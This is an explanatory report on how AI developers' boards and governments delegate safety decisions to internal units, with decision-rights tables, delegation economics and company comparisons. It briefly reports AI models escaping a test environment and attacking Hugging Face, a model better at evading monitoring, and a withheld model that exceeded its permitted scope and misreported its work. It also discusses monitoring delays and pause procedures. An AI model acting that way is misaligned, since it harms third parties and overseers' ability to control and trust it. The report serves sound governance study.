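# Internal safety units at frontier AI developers: how boards and governments delegate safety decisions and hold the units to account

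## What an internal safety unit is, and what it means to delegate to one

An internal safety unit is a team, officer or committee inside an AI company assigned to assess or limit the risks of the company's models. This report covers units at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Boards and chief executives delegate safety decisions to these units, which means they let the units make or shape those decisions but remain answerable for the results. Governments do something similar when they let a company judge the safety of its own model and ask it to account for that judgement.

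Internal safety units became formal in 2023. That year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. The first developer adopted one in September. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that established a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to the AGORA database's entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. By December 2025, METR had compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

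### One release decision

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. Before that, somebody had to decide that the public could have it.

Some of the evidence came from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological misuse. It got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio tested an early variant with one layer of protection, the separate classifiers that guard against dangerous biology, switched off. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a changed variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a single layer. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November.

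OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the fullest public description of how safety decisions are made inside a company. Staff test the model and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls an ability "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it threatens to open an unprecedented one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

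A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how harm could come about and the safeguards against it. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

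GPT-6.2 Astra may not have gone through this exact process. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted the day after the release, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review to advance from each stage to the next, and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 version, the group reviews every deployment that the framework covers. The blog post may be loosely worded, or the group may have lost its guaranteed role in the process.

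A developer can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did in September with the preceding model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its permitted scope and authority and in how it reported its work to users, according to an AFP report carried in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*.

### Who does what

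Companies use the word "safety" for people with quite different jobs. Some test models for danger. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its Preparedness team as having the task of identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities. It also listed research teams that try to make models reliable, and platform teams that write usage policies, watch for abuse and take enforcement action. These other teams limit risk but don't judge whether a model may be released.

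Groups that recommend, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, use the testers' evidence to form a judgement, which is a separate skill from testing. A test can show that a model helps a novice with a step in a biological protocol, but whether the safeguards are enough also depends on who will get access and on what other companies' models already make possible, which OpenAI's group must consider.

Other developers assign safety decisions to named officers. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together make decisions on the capability and safeguards reports. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist the final authority to say that a product is safe to ship.

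Board committees provide oversight and consist of directors, who don't run the company day to day. The best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Titles can be misleading. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, is a management committee made up of the general counsel and three managers responsible for AI and technology risk.

Auditors check the work of all the others. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Transluce, for example, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), rather than test a model as SecureBio did. Outside assessors aren't part of the developer's safety unit, though some now work inside its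 offices, and a company can also employ its own auditors. In the policy METR compared, Anthropic promised both internal and third-party reviews of its compliance, but limited the third-party review to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

### Four strengths of decision right

A decision right is a person's or group's power over a decision. Decision rights come in four strengths, which are most easily told apart by what happens if the holder does nothing.

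| Right | What the holder can do | If the holder does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Put a recommendation before the person who decides | The decision can go ahead | The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, on a release |
| Approve | Give or withhold a consent that the process requires | The decision waits | The same group, on threat models |
| Veto | Block or reverse what somebody else has decided | The decision stands | OpenAI's board, on a release |
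| Decide finally | Settle the matter | The matter stays open | Cohere's chief scientist, on a release, in METR's comparison |

OpenAI's advisory group appears twice in the table because it has different rights over different decisions. On releases, it only advises. Under the 2025 framework, leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". But the group must approve the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds. It also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

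OpenAI's chief executive makes "all final decisions", but the board may reverse them. In practice, a release goes ahead unless the directors act, which requires them first to learn that something is wrong.

An advisory group can have more influence than its formal powers suggest. OpenAI committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and to letting employees request a summary of its recommendation. Employees can therefore find out if the chief executive overrides the group (decides against its recommendation). This makes overriding the group harder, but a determined executive can still do it.

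### Two chains of delegation

The first chain runs inside the company, from the board to the chief executive to the safety unit. Parliamentary government follows the same pattern, with voters delegating to members of parliament, members to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), points out that accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction, so everyone in the middle has two roles. OpenAI's chief executive is the board's agent and the advisory group's principal, so he answers to the board for a decision and the advisory group answers to him.

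The second chain of delegation starts with the state. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define their own risk tiers and to report on their models to the EU's AI Office. This is delegation in a looser sense than the board's, because neither government is handing over a licensing power it used to exercise. Each leaves the release decision with the company and attaches duties to it. A government that does this still relies on the company's judgement, and voters may well hold the government responsible if that judgement fails.

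OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, names the legal entities at the company end of this chain. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible under the European code, with its directors overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. But for details of how release decisions are made, the framework refers back to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which describes one advisory group and one chief executive. The Irish directors, the Californian officials and the parent's board committee therefore all depend heavily on the same few people. If those people miss a danger, or their superiors play it down, both chains can fail together.

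### Why delegate, and what can go wrong

Boards delegate safety decisions to internal units partly for their expertise. Few directors could have worked out why one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused dangerous requests and another did not. Boards also delegate for speed. SecureBio's work took 18 days from first access to final report, and a board that meets once a quarter could have missed all of it.

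Third, a principal may delegate because it doesn't trust itself. Nicholas Caputo (2024) draws the comparison with the US Federal Reserve in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. A president in direct control of the central bank might overstimulate the economy before every election, so the law gives the bank's governors staggered 14-year terms and protection from dismissal without cause, and the bank doesn't depend on Congress for its money. A developer under pressure to release a model faces a similar temptation. Its promise to be careful is more credible if it has handed the decision to people it can't easily remove or overrule.

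By that standard, OpenAI's 2025 arrangement provides expertise and speed but very little commitment. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair to one-year terms and can decide without them. Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and give the unit dedicated funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would create friction and slow decisions, and he doesn't think internal structures can replace outside regulation.

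The principal's first risk is ignorance. The unit knows more about the model than the people it reports to, and they can't easily tell a careful assessment from a convenient one. Caputo, writing about OpenAI's structure in 2024, saw a worse version of this problem, because the board relied on groups whose members the chief executive chose for the information it needed to check the chief executive. The 2025 text leaves this mostly in place. The board's committee can require reports, but they come from OpenAI's leadership. Employees can also get bad news out of the team by raising concerns about violations.

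The other risk is that the company pays the people who restrain it and can rearrange their work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW, which updated its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) to reflect the denial. The dispute is largely about whether "disbanded" is the right word. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, divide the work, and OpenAI says they report to Jain. There is a reasonable case for the change, since warnings can pile up unread in a central team, and OpenAI did slow its next model in early August over its cyber capabilities. But a safety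 unit only weakly constrains a company that can reorganize it at will.

### Accountability, and why publishing is not enough

If the unit may be wrong and the company may be tempted, somebody has to be able to hold them to account. "Accountability" is often used as little more than praise, but Bovens gives it a definition that can be checked. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court or an auditor. The consequences needn't be formal penalties, and can include a veto or a ruined reputation, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

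A system card does not meet this definition. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card publicly on the day of release. Within days, Mowshowitz had reviewed it and objected to much of it, including the finding that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some forms of monitoring. OpenAI had no duty to answer him. Bovens allows for informal forums, such as journalists, so a critic whom the company felt bound to answer might count. Publishing a card doesn't create a forum, but it is still valuable because it gives a real one information to work with.

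METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it counted intentions to set up oversight of any kind, a looser standard than Bovens's. The passage it quotes from Google DeepMind says that the company "aims" to share information with governments in certain cases and "may" consider telling others. The passage does not oblige the company to do either, and it gives governments no power to question the company or impose a consequence. By contrast, OpenAI's board committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a release, which formally meets Bovens's test.

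A forum need not be the principal. Bovens counts courts as forums, although they delegate nothing to the parties before them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whether or not the claim succeeds, OpenAI has to respond to it before a court that can rule against the company.

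Auditors are in a weaker position. Under Apollo's terms, set out in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo also can't punish anyone. Bovens saw the same limit in ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose failures and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. An assessor of this kind needs a more powerful body to report to. Anthropic moved in that direction in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust sits above the company, and its members have no financial stake in it.

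Even a powerful forum needs to know whom to question. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. TNW noted that when OpenAI slowed its model in August 2026, the company did not say who had made the decision. A board or regulator that wanted to know why OpenAI acted then, and not a month earlier, would first have had to find out whom to ask.

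## Choosing which safety decisions to delegate, and who holds them now

A board or chief executive could delegate at least seven kinds of safety decision: which threat models to use, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards are sufficient, whether staff may use it internally, whether to pause training, whether to release the model, and whether to grant exceptions to the rules. The release decision gets most of the public attention, but the people who made the earlier decisions have largely determined what information the person deciding on release will see.

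### What there is to delegate

A company's choice of threat models determines which dangers it tests for. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion on these grounds and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, removing nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the company gave no explanation. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had given a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. Two companies with similar models can evidently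 apply their formal safety processes to different dangers.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on test scores and partly on judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, and its Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. OpenAI says in its May 2026 governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule this out. Anthropic, by contrast, determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

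Someone has to decide what the wording of a threshold means. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that AI capabilities would advance twice as fast. It could also mean that researchers would be twice as productive, which is probably easier to reach because progress depends on computing power as well as people. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

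Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but deciding whether safeguards are sufficient also means choosing how much remaining risk to accept, which no measurement can settle. In its framework, OpenAI also asks the advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This request is reasonable, but it also steers the group toward less disruptive recommendations when it is in doubt.

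Internal deployment means that a company's own staff and systems use a model before or without a public release. Such a model may have access to the company's code and to the systems that train its successor. Under OpenAI's May 2026 framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may be "approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not name an approver. For the most capable agents, the approver is presumably the chief executive, because the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic includes internal models in its published risk assessments when it determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, so outsiders can read about these risks only after someone inside the company has judged them significant.

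A pause in training can be partly automatic. In its 2025 text, OpenAI says that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under a rule like this, whoever declares the threshold crossed in effect orders the pause, so people who don't want a pause have a reason to argue about the threshold.

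Exceptions to safety rules are easy to overlook. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the other developer. Other exceptions are unwritten. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. Either someone decided that the model didn't need monitoring, or nobody considered whether it did.

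### The condition for delegating

Economists have a simple way of working out when to delegate. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and again in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal knows what it wants but not which action will achieve it, and can delegate the choice to an agent that knows more about the actions but wants something slightly different.

Suppose a model needs θ extra days of testing before release. The board doesn't know θ, but it knows from experience that θ has mean m and variance s². Suppose also that the loss grows with the square of the error, so being four days off is four times as bad as being two days off.

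If the board decides alone, it does best to choose the average. Its expected loss is E[(m − θ)²], which is the variance, s². Now let it delegate to a safety unit that can see θ but always errs by a fixed number of days, b, from the board's point of view. The unit chooses θ + b, and the loss is b² every time. The board should therefore delegate when

b² < s².

With s = 10 and b = 4, the board's loss is 16 if it delegates and 100 if it makes an uninformed decision itself. Delegating is therefore far better for the board, even though the unit's priorities differ slightly from its own.

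Real units also make mistakes. If a unit's errors are random, with mean zero and variance e², the expected loss from delegating rises to b² + e². With e = 6 it is 52, still well below the 100 from the board's own guess. With e = 10, the unit knows no more than the board, so delegating to it brings no gain even if it is completely loyal (b = 0).

Holmström's larger point was that a principal can delegate within limits. Suppose every value of θ within a range is equally likely, which makes the range about 35 days wide when s = 10. If the unit always asks for four days too many, the board's best limit is a cap four days below the top of the range. The unit then chooses freely up to the cap, and the expected loss falls from 16 to about 13.5.

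The board could also ask for advice and keep the decision, as OpenAI's chief executive does with the Safety Advisory Group. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two arrangements, building on a model of strategic advice by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). A board that knows the unit leans towards longer testing will discount its advice. The unit, expecting this, will exaggerate, until the board can believe only very coarse messages. In the example, the unit can credibly tell the board only whether the right number is low or high, and the expected loss is 41. Dessein showed that when all values are equally likely, delegation beats advice whenever the advice carries any information.

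His result assumes that the board can't check what the unit tells it. A safety unit's advice usually comes with results from tests that someone else can rerun, so the 41 probably understates an advisory group's value. The group would be much less valuable if the board saw only a summary.

Some evidence suggests that principals behave as the theory predicts. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that the US Congress gives agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency, which corresponds to a larger b, and more discretion in technically complicated areas, which corresponds to a larger s.

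### Where the model breaks down

Squared losses are wrong for a dangerous model because they count too much caution and too little as equally bad. Four unnecessary days of testing cost four days of revenue, but a company can't undo a biological attack or the theft of a model. If an error towards haste is weighted a hundred times as heavily as an equal error towards caution, a unit that asks for four days too few incurs a loss of 1,600, while one that asks for four too many still incurs a loss of 16 (four squared). The board should then care much more about the direction of the unit's bias than about its size.

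The bias, b, can also change, depending partly on what will follow from the unit's decision. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, and Williams and Freund report that the company itself argued this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. If the pressure of a launch raises b from 4 to 12, the loss from delegating rises from 16 to 144, and the board would have done better to guess. A board could easily miss this change if it measured the unit's bias when no launch was near.

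The board can also pay outside assessors to reduce its uncertainty. If their findings cut it from 10 to 3, the loss from deciding alone is 9 plus the fee, which may well be less than the loss of 16 from delegating. Even a board that never intends to make the decision itself can use outside findings to estimate b, which it would otherwise have to accept without checking.

These three corrections suggest that different decisions need different arrangements. Declaring that a threshold has been crossed takes a lot of expertise, so a board should delegate it, preferably to people who don't bear the consequences. The technical half of judging safeguards is similar. The other half is deciding how much risk to accept. The board should keep that decision, because it is the board's job and the unit knows no more about it than the board does.

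It makes sense to let relatively junior staff pause a system but require senior approval to restart it, because an unnecessary pause of a few hours wastes some computing time, while failing to pause when necessary can allow irreversible harm. Long pauses are expensive, so more senior staff should take over the decision after a day or so.

Threat models change slowly, so a board has time to get a second opinion on them. It should get one, because nobody tests for a danger that the threat models leave out. I expect the largest bias in decisions about exceptions, since the people who ask for an exception usually benefit from it.

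 Holmström's cap suits them: the unit can grant small exceptions that expire on a set date, and anything larger goes to the board.

The decision to release a model depends on every other consideration, including commercial and political facts that executives know better than the safety unit does. There is a good case for leaving the final decision with the executives and giving the unit or the board the right to block a release. Williams and Freund suggest a version of this for Anthropic, in which the board would have to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. They say this would take relatively little to adopt.

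### Who holds the decisions

The table below shows who advises, decides and can block a release at seven developers. It draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the entries may depend on the date of the version used.

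| Developer and date of text | Assesses and advises | Decides | Can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Preparedness staff test; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a designee | The board, informed by its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, 2026 (version 3) | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case rests on marginal risk |
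| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safety teams test and draft a response plan | One or more review councils | No separate body named |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No separate body named |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Subject experts | Executive officers or their delegates | No separate body named |
| Amazon, 2025 | The evaluation team | Senior leadership | No separate body named |
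| xAI, 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | No post named | No separate body named |

#### OpenAI

It is hard to say who now makes OpenAI's safety judgements about biology and cybersecurity. TNW reported in August that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI had not named the senior people who took over those judgements. Yet its May 2026 governance framework still lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the officers who may propose changes to that document.

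The chair of the advisory group makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership appoints the chair and expects to rotate the post. If a danger develops quickly, the company can ask the group for an urgent review, and the chair coordinates the immediate response with leadership. In an emergency, the group's independent judgement may therefore depend on one person whom the chief executive chose.

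More is publicly known about the board's side. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, has joined it. The committee is part of the nonprofit Foundation's board but oversees safety across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Christiano also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), that company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, under agreements with two state attorneys general.

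The advisory group also reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* itself and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject like any other. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process for changing the May 2026 governance framework and determine which updates it needs. Material changes go to the board committee and the Irish subsidiary's directors "for oversight", which is less than a right to approve them.

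#### Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop if it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. Semafor described this as a binary trigger, under which training would stop at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research.

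Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. They still saw a loss in the rewrite, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and a published report is not. Their view of the rewrite improved as they studied it. They thought two new kinds of published document, a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, would make the company more transparent. On balance, they also preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

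Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation. The company says the goals in the roadmap are not hard commitments either. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the public models together and gives the company's reasons for going ahead.

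The important change for delegation is in the right to pause. Under the old policy, whoever declared that a threshold had been crossed could start a process that led, at least in principle, to a halt. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, but this freedom belongs to the company as a whole, so employees can't tell from it who may decide to pause.

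The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy and, together with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes the earlier steps, in which internal experts draft the report and the company seeks comments from inside and outside. If both approvals are required, the officer can hold up a report by refusing to approve it. That is a stronger right than OpenAI's advisory group has over a release, but it applies to a report that covers many models, not to each launch.

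Anthropic requires a higher level of approval when its case rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models have already created. A company under competitive pressure will find this argument the most tempting, since it can be used to justify almost any release once a rival has made a similar one. Williams and Freund write that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report that relies on this argument, while Samadi writes that the board or the Trust must. If Samadi is right, a board that wanted to proceed would not need the Trust's consent.

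Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic was assessing itself. Version 3.0 guaranteed an independent review of a Risk Report only if both the model was "highly capable", a very high threshold, and the company had significantly redacted the report. The powers over outside review that the Trust gained in April partly meet this objection. Anthropic must now also brief the Trust regularly, so the trustees have some chance of knowing when to ask for a review.

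The Trust also has power over who sits on the board. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the terms. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. That control lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

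Public shareholders will therefore find it very hard to force a faster release by replacing the board. The arrangement restrains the founders less, and they include the chief executive. Outside the marginal-risk cases, the Trust can influence a release only indirectly and slowly, by electing directors who might overrule or replace the chief executive. Its power to elect directors does not expire, but an amendment could change it.

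#### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind gives its safety decisions to committees. Its February 2025 framework named three that might review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It listed them as examples, so a reader can't tell which council would handle a given model or what would happen if two of them disagreed. Samadi describes a later version as a formal sequence, from early-warning tests through mitigation to acceptance of the remaining risk, with a written safety case for models that reach a critical level. The sequence is more detailed than OpenAI's in places, but an outsider still needs to know who accepts the remaining risk.

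Executives make the decision at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's framework is the most specific about who must be told when a model exceeds a critical threshold. The evaluation team reports to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. The security officer and the lawyers have no obvious stake in the launch, which gives some protection against the senior vice-president's interest in it. xAI's framework makes risk owners responsible for reducing particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. That helps when a problem needs fixing, but a risk owner doesn't necessarily have the power to stop a release.

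### Powers without a named owner

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine AI developers' published documents, asking the kind of question an engineer inspecting a chemical plant would ask about who is allowed to close each valve. Aurelio Carlucci is at the University of Oxford and Jakub Kryś is at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The other two researchers are independent.

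They modelled a generic developer, rather than a particular company, from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation, and imagined it using an AI agent internally to write code. They then applied three methods of hazard analysis from established safety engineering. The most relevant is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which engineers use on a design before it is built. They use it to check whether each control has somebody to operate it, whether that person gets the necessary information, and whether different controllers' responsibilities fit together. The researchers first recorded what the published rules left out, then compared the requirements they had derived with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts.

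This produced about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents covered access controls, sandboxes and monitoring in much more detail than who sets the policies behind them. Four powers or duties had no named owner: maintaining the access policy; assessing catastrophic risk and sending the quarterly summaries; reporting incidents; and pausing, restricting or rerouting a model. California law already requires some of this work, so leaving it unassigned is more serious than a gap in a voluntary policy.

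Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents named somebody who could expand a model's use, by allowing a temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. In a dispute, a manager who wants to go ahead can cite a written power, while a colleague who wants to stop must first establish that anyone has the authority to do so.

The other two methods dealt with how controls fail in use. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis is used to identify actions that are unsafe, for example because they come at the wrong time. One example was a shutdown order that reaches an AI agent after it has done the damage. The order is late even though nobody misjudges the danger, because the warning sits in a queue or the company's authorisation procedure takes too long.

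The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is used to find harm that comes from ordinary variation in work that is going roughly as planned. Using it, the researchers described permission exceptions accumulating, reviewers facing more code than they can read, and alerts being removed because they had never caught anything. Each change might be sensible on its own, but the same pressures drive all of them, so several safeguards can weaken together. This is a good reason to make one named person responsible for counting exceptions, even if many people can grant them.

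The study has considerable limits. The researchers acknowledge that someone inside a company may hold a job even if no public document names them. Because the study combines several companies' documents, it may also show gaps that no single company has. The methods depend on judgement, so another team could have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. The researchers used language models to help analyse the sources and suggest scenarios, though they reviewed the output themselves. They had no operating data and chose not to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. Their findings are best used as a list of questions for a developer, most of which a board can answer in an afternoon by asking who holds each job.

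OpenAI partly addressed pausing two months later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which automated investigators examine suspicious activity by a model. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol.

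The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because uncertainty is enough to stop the activity and nobody has to persuade an executive that the danger is real. It also gives this power to people who are close to the work and can use it at short notice. But it lists three teams without naming a single person, and research staff may want their own experiment to continue.

The other weakness is delay. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to clear it. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone followed the procedure. Carlucci and colleagues had already listed a 30-minute monitoring delay among their concerns, because an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

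## Writing the mandate and protecting the unit's independence

A developer could close most of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found by stating in the unit's mandate who holds each power. The mandate needs about ten clauses, covering scope, the events that trigger a review, decision rights, what happens if nobody decides, access to information, appointment and removal, budget, overrides, records and a review date. These clauses matter most when the unit wants to stop something that the company wants to do, so a drafter should ask how each one would hold up in that dispute.

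One of the most detailed public examples came from OpenAI's change of corporate form. OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and the first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI later sought to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit that controls the commercial arm, agreed in October 2025 not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments.

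The two most important commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power matters because thresholds can be wrong, and without it the company could release a model that passed every test despite objections from the people who know it best. Both commitments also appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

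Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But they also made those powers harder to take away. The nonprofit must now notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

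### Scope

A drafter can define a unit's scope with a list of models, activities and harms, or with a broad phrase. A broad phrase covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a list leaves out, but somebody has to interpret the phrase later, probably during a dispute.

The agreements use a broad phrase, "safety and security". Kolter told O'Brien that it includes the effect of chatbots on people's mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But in its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The campaigners asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The public can't work out the answer because OpenAI hasn't published the board resolution of 15 September 2024 or the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which together give the committee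 its authority.

The committee's clearest power is over releases. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so there was no release to halt. The committee also oversees safety processes for "model development", which may well include testing, but the public text doesn't make clear whether the committee could order a test stopped.

A sensible scope clause uses a broad phrase, lists things that are always included, and names a person or group to settle doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has its Safety Advisory Group decide whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. If nobody is named, the team that wants to launch a model can avoid a review by deciding that the model doesn't need one.

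### How wording moves a duty

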